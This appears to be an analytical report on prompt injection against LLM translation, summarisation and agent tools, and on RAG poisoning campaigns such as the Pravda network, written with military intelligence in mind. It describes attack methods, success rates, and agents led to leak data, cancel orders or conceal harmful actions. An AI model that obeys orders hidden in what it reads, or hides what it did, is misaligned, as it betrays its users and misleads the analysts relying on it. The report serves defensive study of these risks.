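An attacker who expects the enemy to use an LLM can write instructions to the model in the text itself. Suppose a captured letter mentions Thursday's landing and ends with an instruction for any AI reading it to leave out the date. A linguist would translate the instruction with the rest of the letter and would probably report it, but an LLM may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, requires only a sentence in ordinary language, with no calculation or access to the training data.

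The weakness arises because an LLM receives the user's instruction, I, and the foreign text, x, as a single stream of tokens. If an attacker has put his own instruction, i, into the text, the model computes the probability of an output y as P(y | I, x + i) instead of P(y | I, x). Nothing in the formula marks i as material to translate rather than an order to follow. Developers put markers between the two parts and train models to give the user's part priority, but this only makes the right output more probable. A report by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, also concludes that LLMs do not separate instructions from other data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

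NLLB, a dedicated NMT system from Meta, does not accept instructions, as *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) notes. It would therefore translate an attacker's order like any other sentence. But it is still vulnerable to poisoned data and misspellings, and users have a good reason to replace it with an LLM. In the same paper's tests, an LLM with 27 billion weights translated better than NLLB in every language, and one with 12 billion did about as well as NLLB. An LLM with 4 billion weights did much worse, so the case for switching is weaker on small devices that work offline.

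Using neural machine translation (NMT) does not protect the later stages. If an LLM then summarises the translation, it receives the attacker's order in fluent English.

### Questions answered instead of translated

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) ran the first detailed test of this attack on translation. They asked models from six families, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, to translate 817 factual questions. For the attack, they put a sentence before each question telling the model to answer it rather than translate it.

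The researchers needed to tell answers from translations, and BLEU could not do this. One question asked which films Australia still bans for being offensive. A good translation scored 23, while an output claiming that Australia bans no films for that reason scored 39, because it shared more wording with the reference. The researchers therefore measured the share of outputs that ended in a question mark. The table shows this share, averaged over the models tested in each direction.

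| Direction | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.904 | 0.629 |
| French to English | 0.926 | 0.734 |
| English to German | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| English to French | 0.739 | 0.545 |

The attack lowered the share by 19 to 28 percentage points, about equally in both directions. Translation from English started lower because the models often answered English questions even when nobody had told them to. The researchers suggest that the models stray from the task more with English because they were trained on so much of it. That would favour an agency that translates into English, although the averages don't cover exactly the same models in both directions.

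Counting question marks is a crude measure. Llama 2 often repeated an English question without translating it, which counted as a success. A mistranslation that was still a question would also have counted as a success. Blank outputs from other models counted as failures.

Larger models sometimes did worse. When the GPT-3 models translated from English into German or French under attack, accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes and fell sharply at the largest, which has 175 billion weights. A plausible explanation is that a more capable model follows any instruction better, including the attacker's. But two later models of about the same size resisted the attacks much better, so training matters as well as size.

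A worked example in the prompt also helped. When the researchers gave Llama 2 one sentence with its translation before the question, larger versions no longer did steadily worse than smaller ones. But the chat version translated ordinary questions less well with the example than without it.

The same two researchers, Miceli-Barone and Sun, then attacked the systems in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) describes five forms of attack. One was the plain order from the earlier study. The other four imitated a finished translation followed by a new task. They varied in whether they included an example of the new task, and in whether they used ordinary text or JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. An LLM, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each output was a translation, an answer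 or neither. The table covers the plain order and the simplest imitation.

| Type of system | Plain order: no final question mark | Plain order: judged an answer | Imitation: no final question mark | Imitation: judged an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 38% | 46% | 16% | 39% |
| LLMs trained further for translation | 5% | 26% | 8% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 6% | 14% | 8% | 32% |
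| Other systems | 28% | 22% | 41% | 30% |

The two measures give very different results. The judge classed 32 per cent of the online services' outputs as answers, but only 8 per cent lacked a question mark, and answers seldom end in one. The judge also classed about 6 per cent of outputs as answers when there was no attack. Because the judge is also an LLM, the injected order in the text may have caused it to misclassify outputs. The higher figures for the online services and the translation-trained LLMs are therefore probably overestimates.

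By both measures, a plain order worked best on general LLMs, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. These models had four worked examples in their prompts, so examples are not a reliable defence. The results for "other systems" do not show that conventional NMT networks follow orders, because the group mixes several designs, some unknown, and many of its members translated poorly. Even without an attack, 22 per cent of their outputs lacked the final question mark.

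An attacker doesn't have to write in English. Miceli-Barone and Sun compared attacks in English with attacks in the source language for translation from Czech to Ukrainian and from Japanese to Chinese. When the plain order was in English, general LLMs answered the question 23 percentage points less often, but the online services answered it 17 points more often.

### What newer translators do

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence is more scattered.

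Google Translate switched to Gemini models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. In February 2026, users found that the service sometimes answered a question typed in Chinese if they added a line in English asking for an answer. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that one such question worked about half the time. Several readers could not reproduce the effect, and some saw it on a computer but not on a phone, which suggests that Google was running different models for different users. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) linked the fault to the service's "Advanced" mode and reported that the "Classic" mode did not have it.

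These trials were informal, and Google may have changed the service since. They still show that a supplier can replace the model behind a translation service without users noticing much difference. If an armed force had tested the service for the faults of NMT, those tests would not cover the faults of the new model.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *BASIS*, attacking six open models. Each attack ordered the model to output an exact phrase, such as a line from a film, instead of doing its task. The table gives the attack success rate for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, calculated from how many of 500 attacks it resisted. Each row adds a precaution to those in the row above.

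| How the prompt presented the text | Translation | Summary | Question about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, then the text | 89% | 99.8% | 52% |
| Tags around the text | 72% | 98% | 16% |
| Task repeated after the text | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Warning to ignore orders in the text | 38% | 6% | 4% |

Careful prompts helped a lot with summaries but much less with translation, which was the most vulnerable of the four tasks across all six models. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model told to reproduce its input faithfully is more likely to act on orders within it. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because a faithful translation has to include the attacker's sentence, and the automatic rules might have counted some faithful translations as successful attacks.

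The test has other limits as a guide to military use. The models translated into Chinese, whereas an English-speaking agency mostly needs translation into English. The attacks also followed fixed patterns, and an attacker who can optimise the text against a model succeeds far more often. In another of the team's experiments, on a smaller Qwen model that classified the tone of short texts, 10 per cent of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with at least 90 per cent of the optimised ones. The team tried only 50 of each kind of optimised attack and assumed that the attacker had the model's weights. That assumption is realistic if an armed force uses an open model, because anyone can download its weights.

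The competition results suggest that LLMs trained specifically for translation may be harder to divert. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that one of them, Tower, tended to keep its own translation style regardless of the instructions in the prompt. This is inconvenient for users who want a particular tone, but it probably also makes an attacker's orders less effective.

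Researchers who use general LLMs as translators already take precautions. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the prompt for translating test material tells the model to treat the source as plain text and not to follow instructions in it. Such a warning is worth having but can't be relied on, according to Qin and colleagues' figures.

### Assistants that read documents

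An attacker has more to gain from an assistant that summarises or ranks many documents. One captured or scraped document could contain an order to leave that document out, play down a unit's strength or rank another report first. The attacker also has many places to plant such an order, since GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's LLM service, can draw on both uploaded documents and public web pages.

No one has publicly tested this on a military assistant, but there is a close parallel in academic publishing. Some scientists use LLMs to write their reviews of papers for journals and conferences, often against the rules. In June 2025, readers found hidden requests for a favourable review in several online papers. A reviewer who uses an LLM is like an analyst who asks an assistant to rate a foreign-language document, except that the reviewer can read the language of the paper.

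Studies differ on how well such orders work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden texts from real papers and found that GPT-4o ignored the request to leave out the paper's weaknesses. The model gave high ratings both with and without the hidden text, so the small test could not show any effect on ratings. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), a larger study with human reviews for comparison, reports that even simple hidden instructions create a high risk of manipulated scores. The result probably depends on the wording, the model and how favourable its reviews are without the hidden text.

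A writer can hide an order by printing it in white on a white page. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a less conspicuous method, which uses a doctored font to show ordinary words on the page while the file contains different ones. Like look-alike letters, the hidden order disappears if someone prints and scans the page. An order in plain view survives scanning, and a spoken one could in principle survive speech recognition, so prompt injection could also reach the LLM through a voice intercept. Nobody seems to have tested this over military radio.

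### Agents that can act

An agent is an LLM that can use tools, for example to search files, send email or run programs. An injected order can make it use these tools as well as write text. Google warns in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* that emails, documents and calendar invitations may contain instructions to leak a user's data.

Help Net Security describes two demonstrations of how far the effects of one document can spread. In GeminiJack, instructions in shared documents or calendar entries took effect when an employee's search retrieved them, and made the assistant send company data outside the company. In Morris II, an email containing an order entered the collection that an AI email assistant used for RAG. The assistant then wrote new emails containing both the same order and confidential information, so the attack could spread to other people's assistants.

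A closed military network would make it harder to send data out, but it would not stop an agent from changing a priority score, deleting a record or copying the attacker's order into a report that another LLM later reads. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Public accounts of the interactive assistants in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, do not list their permissions.

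### How often attacks on current models succeed

Published success rates for these attacks in 2026 range from zero to about a fifth. The largest test with human attackers was a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded and that every model failed at least once. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took a harmful action and concealed it.

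Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are among the lowest, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The highest average in the table comes from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included some much older models. Its lower figure comes from automatic checks and its higher one from an LLM judge.

| Test | What the rate measures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
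| Public competition, 13 models | Single attempts by people, by model | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| General test by the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5 | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| The same test, Claude Opus 4.8 | Success after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Browser agent, Claude Opus 5 alone | Test scenarios | 3.7% |
| Browser agent, Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards | 129 test scenarios | 0% |
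| *INFUSE*, average over models | Runs with an attack | 15.4% to 19.6% |

The rows measure different things and don't form a ranking. Even tests by one company can be hard to compare across models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so results for other companies' models should be read with caution. Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would face.

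OpenAI has not published a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on its test of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, but says the model fails six times less often than GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The company trained the newer model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and calls its previous models "highly vulnerable" to it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) also describes a trial on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a $100 item for the same price and cancel another customer's order.

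Models have become more resistant, but in the competition a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its general ability. An armed force that runs an older or smaller model on a closed network may therefore be less protected than the newest figures suggest. Attacks that beat the most robust models in the competition also worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. An attacker could therefore practise on the best public model to prepare an attack on a weaker military one.

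Even a low success rate adds up over many documents. If each of 1,000 planted documents had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because an order that fails once will probably fail again in a similar document. The competitors could also see the whole conversation and adjust their attacks, which an enemy outside a closed network could not do. But the enemy can still vary the wording of the orders, and may need only one to succeed.

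Few real-world attacks are known. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications in August 2026, although it had few incidents on record. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will get past the boundary between instructions and data, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Some newer designs try to enforce that boundary outside the model.

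### Obvious failures and convincing ones

Nearly all the evidence on translation concerns failures that a reader would notice. If an analyst asks for a translation of a letter and gets the answer to a question or a line from a film, he knows something has gone wrong. He can give the letter to a linguist, who will find the instruction in it.

A person who looks at the output will easily spot such a failure, but automatic sorting may score the output too low for anyone to open it. The same can happen when a model refuses to translate. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some material it classed as offensive or harmful. When the prompt included guidelines on preserving profanity, it refused up to 8 per cent of the requests in two collections of social media text. A sender might exploit this by adding abuse to a message, without giving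 the model any order.

A fluent translation with one false detail, such as Tuesday in place of Thursday, would be far more dangerous. No published experiment appears to have measured how often prompt injection produces such a translation in a current LLM. Sun and Miceli-Barone proposed a related test but left it to future work. It would use false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, to see whether a model translates them as written or changes them to match what it has learned about the world.

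The attack may be possible, because LLMs readily replace one term with another when a user supplies a glossary, and older ones followed much cruder orders in the text itself. The competition also showed that injected orders can make agents hide what they have done. But the attacker needs the model both to change the word and to leave the order out of the translation. If the model translates the order too, an analyst who reads the English will see it. A summary is an easier target because readers expect it to leave things out.

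The attacker also has to leave the order in the document, where a linguist or a scanning program may find it. He can avoid that risk by leaving out the order and writing something false for the assistant to retrieve and repeat.

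## Can planted documents mislead tools that search and summarise?

An attacker can publish a false statement on a website, or leave it in files he expects the enemy to capture, and wait for an AI assistant to retrieve it. Researchers call this RAG poisoning. Unlike poisoned training data, a planted document does not change the model. If anyone notices the false statement, it can pass for an honest mistake.

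Suppose an analyst asks an assistant when the landing will take place, and an attacker has planted a report that says Tuesday. The report can change the answer only if the search step selects it and the LLM bases its answer on it rather than on any other documents selected.

### Being found and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) defined these two conditions precisely in *PoisonedRAG*. The retrieval condition is that a planted passage is among the k passages most similar to the question, which the search step gives to the LLM. The generation condition is that the LLM gives the attacker's answer when the planted passage is the only one it receives.

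The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question gets a high score but doesn't answer it. The team therefore built each passage from two parts, one that resembled the question and one that stated the false answer in about 30 words. For each of 100 questions, they planted five such passages in a collection of 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how these passages and simpler kinds of planted text performed against PaLM 2, a Google model.

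| Content of the planted passages | Share that the search step retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement only | 48% | 69% |
| An order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

The planted instruction, a form of prompt injection, worked less well than a plain false statement. In another Wikipedia collection, the false statement worked every time without the question before it, so an ordinary-looking false article may be enough.

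A bigger collection gave almost no protection. The attack succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time even when the planted passages were among 21 million others. Most of those passages are about other subjects and never rank near the top k for the question, much as unrelated clean data does little to prevent poisoning during training.

The attacker needed no access to the search software, the LLM or the rest of the collection, but did have to guess the question, though not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 per cent of the time. However, all the questions had one short answer, such as the name of the person who runs a company. A question about what the enemy is planning this month could retrieve many passages that the attacker did not foresee.

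### When true documents compete

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The search step returned five passages and the team had planted five, so nearly everything the LLM received was false. When the search step returned more than five, the extra passages were genuine and the attack's success rate fell. The rate was also lower when fewer than half of the five returned passages were planted.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes *PoisonedRAG* as effective only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer, and proposes CorruptRAG, an attack meant to be more practical. "Only" may be too strong, since Zou and colleagues' results suggest that planted passages still misled the model on some questions when they were in the minority. But both papers imply that an attacker does best on a subject about which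 little else has been written.

More elaborate systems resisted somewhat better. Two designs that check whether retrieved passages are relevant lowered the attack's success rate to between 73 and 87 per cent. The planted passages passed many of these checks because they were relevant, though false. Against an agent that ran its own searches, the rate was 52 to 72 per cent, perhaps because the agent chose its own search terms.

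All the models in the *PoisonedRAG* tests date from 2023 or earlier. A current model may be better at weighing passages that contradict each other. But if it receives five false passages and no true one, it can compare them only with what it learned in training, which will not include last night's troop movements.

### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the main case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes the network in an audit for NewsGuard, which rates news sites. According to the full text, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces, the network had 150 sites in dozens of languages. A French government agency traced them to TigerWeb, an IT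 company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, found the pages so awkward for people to use that it suspected their main audience was software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", as it recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* (2026).

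That inference about motive is plausible but indirect. The evidence about a different Russian operation is more direct. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions. The plans included imitations of Wikipedia, fake think tanks and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. They show what the contractor intended to do, or at least what it told its clients, but not whether any of it worked.

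### Why two audits disagree

NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5 per cent. The two audits used different questions and scoring methods.

| | NewsGuard's audit | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
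| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. Another third were written to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards, and the rest were worded as if the claim were true. For example, NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots explained the ban, which never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. According to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, none of the answers to that question linked to a Pravda site.

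The audits differ much less in the share of answers with Pravda links than in the failure rate. Both teams found that Pravda pages sometimes reached the chatbots. Their results differ mainly in how often the chatbots then repeated a false claim as true, which depends heavily on how the questions are worded and how the answers are scored. NewsGuard's method is a better guide to what happens when a user already believes the claim, while the yes-or-no questions are closer to what a careful analyst would ask.

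Alyukov and colleagues also disputed the cause, arguing that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 Pravda links came from narrow questions, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy. The three questions about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The team reasons that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, the links would have appeared across all kinds of question.

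But the two explanations overlap. Based on the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, planted text should work best where few true documents compete with it, so a flood of false articles would be most likely to succeed in a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such voids, but they doubt that this one did, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their doubt is about intent, and a false answer misleads an analyst just as much whether or not the campaign targeted the void.

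Retrieval also explains only some of the failures. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link as support. Fourteen came from Gemini, which never linked to the network. The audit could not show whether these errors came from other websites, from training data or from the model's own invention.

Neither audit shows how exposed an intelligence agency would be. Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such claims, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. But many of an analyst's questions fit that description. A military analyst might ask, for example, whether a missile killed generals in a particular town.

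### Follow-ups from 2026

Later tests of newer chatbots also got very different results. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Both repeated the contested claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned against it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 per cent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all its answers).

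One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral once answered with a plain yes, citing the Russian defence ministry. When GDI repeated the question, Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the capture to stating it as settled fact. An analyst who asked only once would not have seen this variation.

The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, created the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent refuted them. These figures are second-hand, from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

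In a smaller test, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots and found the Pravda network cited as a source in only two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey results, population figures and Google search trends, so an error in any of them carries through to the total. It does not measure how many people believed the answers.

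The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of hostile-state sources. Most of these citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely labelled as such. Citations did not increase before the election, so the team attributes them mainly to how the assistants choose sources and sees little sign of a coordinated campaign.

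These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which seems to contradict the data-void explanation, but the studies measured different things. The NATO study counted citations, and the answers it examined were generally factual. GDI and Alyukov and colleagues checked whether answers contained particular false claims. State media can be prominent in searches on well-documented subjects while their false claims appear in answers mainly where nothing contradicts them.

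### Why language changes the odds

A subject may have plenty of coverage in English and almost none in a smaller language. Suppose there are 40 true pages about a harbour in English but only two in the local language, and an attacker plants five false pages in each language. If a search in the local language returns five of the seven pages, at least three must be false. In English, the five false pages would be among 40 true ones.

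Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources least often in the Latvian answers, although Latvian has by far the fewest speakers. Such sources appeared in 4.0 per cent of the Latvian answers, 9.8 per cent of the English ones and 34.6 per cent of the Russian ones. In a comparison with the Swedish election, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9 per cent. The size of the language is therefore not decisive, and the balance of sources in it seems to matter more than their total number. Russia publishes an enormous amount in Russian, while Latvian has its own press and presumably less Russian state material. A small language without an independent press would offer less protection.

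These figures don't mean that a third of the Russian answers were false. Intelligence agencies also want enemy state media in their collections, because an enemy's claims can be informative. The danger is that a claim reaches the analyst without the name of the person who made it.

Translation and summary make that more likely because they can remove the signs readers use to judge a source. According to Centrum.cz, NDR's journalists found wholly invented stories, faked photographs and translation errors on the network's German site. They also found that 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels, including some with names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". A German reader would have several reasons to distrust such a page, but an English summary might turn clumsy German into smooth prose, omit the photographs and refer to the source as "German media".

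A native speaker could also notice a phrase that local people never use, or a town called by its Russian name instead of its Ukrainian one. A translation system that standardises names and tidies grammar would remove both clues. None of these audits measured how much translation impairs analysts' judgement of sources, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### One claim in five documents

Analysts normally trust a report more when separate sources confirm it. This rule fails if the sources have copied one another. In the imaginary example below, the attacker wants the analyst to expect the landing on Tuesday, and he writes only the first document.

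| Document | Language | Where it got the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Post on a Telegram channel | Arabic | The attacker |
| Article on a news site | Arabic | The Telegram post |
| Translated article on another site | English | The Arabic article |
| Entry in an online encyclopaedia | English | The translated article |
| Think-tank briefing | French | The encyclopaedia entry |

An LLM could accurately report that five documents in three languages predict a landing on Tuesday, when all five come from a single source. An analyst would probably take that summary for strong confirmation.

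The mistake can be put into numbers. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a landing on Tuesday, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With n independent reports, the odds become

¼ × 3ⁿ

Five independent reports would raise the probability to about 98 per cent. One report and four copies should raise it only to about 43 per cent, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

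Several steps in the example have real counterparts. The Pravda network republishes the same material on sites that look independent of one another. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's pages. A claim from a sanctioned Russian outlet could therefore reach a chatbot through an encyclopaedia that many people trust. The chatbots DFRLab tested did not mention the network's connection to Russia, even when their source lists included reports that documented it.

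The Volnoye question shows that an LLM can sometimes notice the problem. Claude pointed out that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it had found no independent verification. But the common origin was easy to see because the reports named the ministry, and a campaign that hid its origin would remove that clue.

Copies are also hard to detect by comparing their text. When Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their collection, the attack worked as well as before, because an LLM had worded each planted passage differently. Translating a claim into several languages changes the wording even more. Blocking known propaganda sites may not remove the claim either. When GDI excluded 191 sites in a test on Claude, the sites almost disappeared from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly changed.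 The test covered only 34 matched pairs of answers, too few to show a small effect.

### When open and secret sources share a search

Military tools already combine these kinds of material. The Pentagon's Maven platform draws on commercial data brokers and social media as well as military sensors, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says US military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news, and warns that AI can now fabricate convincing articles, including their sources and quotations. The Pentagon has not published how Maven's LLM searches text, so these reports do not establish that it searches open and classified text together.

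If a tool did search them together, secret reports could provide the competing true documents that weaken an attack. An intercept that puts the landing on Thursday would contradict the planted pages, if the search retrieved it. But a search based only on similarity ignores secrecy and reliability, so a web page written to match the analyst's question could score higher than a terse intercept in which the speaker never uses the word "landing". Designers could correct for this by making the system search the two collections separately or give more weight to trusted sources.

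Unlike the Pravda network, an enemy can also create his own data void, because he decides which units exist and what they are called. If he invents a brigade and publishes a few local news stories, photographs and obituaries about it, no true document will mention the brigade or deny that it exists. He doesn't need to see the analysts' questions, because he can guess what they will ask when an unknown brigade is first mentioned. The deception might still fail if analysts compared the stories with satellite images or intercepts.

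A secret classification can make a planted claim seem more reliable than it is. A summary that combines open and secret sources generally takes the classification of its most secret part. If it doesn't mark the source of each sentence, a commander may read a claim from a public website in a document marked secret, and could easily assume that it came from an agent or an intercept.

Checking the claim may not help if the analyst uses the same sources as the machine. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that analysts and AI systems may both rely on the same corrupted information, because both use resources such as Wikipedia. A claim can also circulate inside an agency. Suppose an analyst includes the planted Tuesday date in a classified report, which is then added to the collection the assistant searches. The next analyst to ask about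 the landing will find the date in both a public article and a classified report, and the report will seem to confirm the article.

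## Has this been done in war, would it be worth doing, and is it lawful?

Several recent works on attacks against military AI had good reason to cite a confirmed attack on a translation or text-analysis system, but none does. Hershkovitz reviews four prominent cases of data poisoning, none involving a military system: a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave in 2016, changes to Wikipedia and the public dataset LAION, the Pravda network's websites, and a study of software that sets doses of the drug warfarin.

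American officers still describe the threat as a future one. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents that "are coming", according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Small Wars Journal compares data poisoning to attacks on Ukraine's power grid by Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, but only as an analogy.

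These works are arguments, overviews and news reports, not systematic searches for incidents. They also draw mainly on unclassified material in English, and could easily miss a case reported in Ukrainian or Chinese. So they cannot establish that no attack has happened, or even that nobody has confirmed one.

A successful attack might also leave no public trace. The victim would want to hide the weakness, the attacker would want to keep the method secret and use it again, and a planted mistranslation can look like an ordinary one. Even ordinary AI errors are hard to trace. Sources told the Associated Press (AP) that it is extremely difficult to tell when AI has contributed to a mistaken strike, because officers combine its output with so much other intelligence.

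### Two mistranslations that nobody planned

Accidental errors are the best public evidence of what deliberately caused errors could do. In 2017, police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them".

The other case comes from the war in Gaza. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's cloud service to handle intercepted calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. One intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew.

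A longer version of the Associated Press story gives an example. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". The software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. People who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and noticed the error.

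The same officer said the system had also wrongly identified high-school students as possible militants. The only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The AP does not say whether a mistranslation of the title caused the error.

All these details come from one anonymous officer. The two versions of the story draw on the same interviews, so they don't corroborate each other. The officer caught both errors he described in detail, so neither shows that a mistranslation killed anyone. His general remark about targeting mistakes may refer to actual strikes, but the AP does not report that it does.

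The Israeli military told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review every translated phone conversation used to identify a target, and that AI makes its intelligence more accurate. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported.

The two cases still show that one wrong word can affect a decision about a person's liberty, and possibly his life, even where the rules require a human check. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because nobody chose the victims of these errors, whereas an attacker would need the error to occur in the right conversation and get past the person checking it. The grenade example suggests that an attacker would have the best chance with a word that has two genuine meanings, because a planted error would look exactly like an honest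 mistake.

The pace of work would also help an attacker. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. With AI, he said, the military approves hundreds a week.

### Why an armed force might try it

The main argument for poisoning an enemy's data is that it takes little effort. An ordinary cyberattack usually requires breaking into a protected system, and propaganda works only if people see it. Hershkovitz points out that data poisoning requires neither, because developers bring the corrupted material into the system themselves.

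Defenders have to pay for screening, audits and repairs, and even then may not know whether the model has been tampered with. A backdoor can also lie dormant until a crisis, so an attacker can prepare it years before needing it.

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to use these advantages by covertly poisoning rivals' military AI, including in peacetime. His article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, 2025) recommends using human agents to get corrupted data into foreign laboratories, contractors and data collections, because this would be difficult to detect and almost impossible to attribute. His examples concern reconnaissance and vehicle recognition, and he does not discuss translation.

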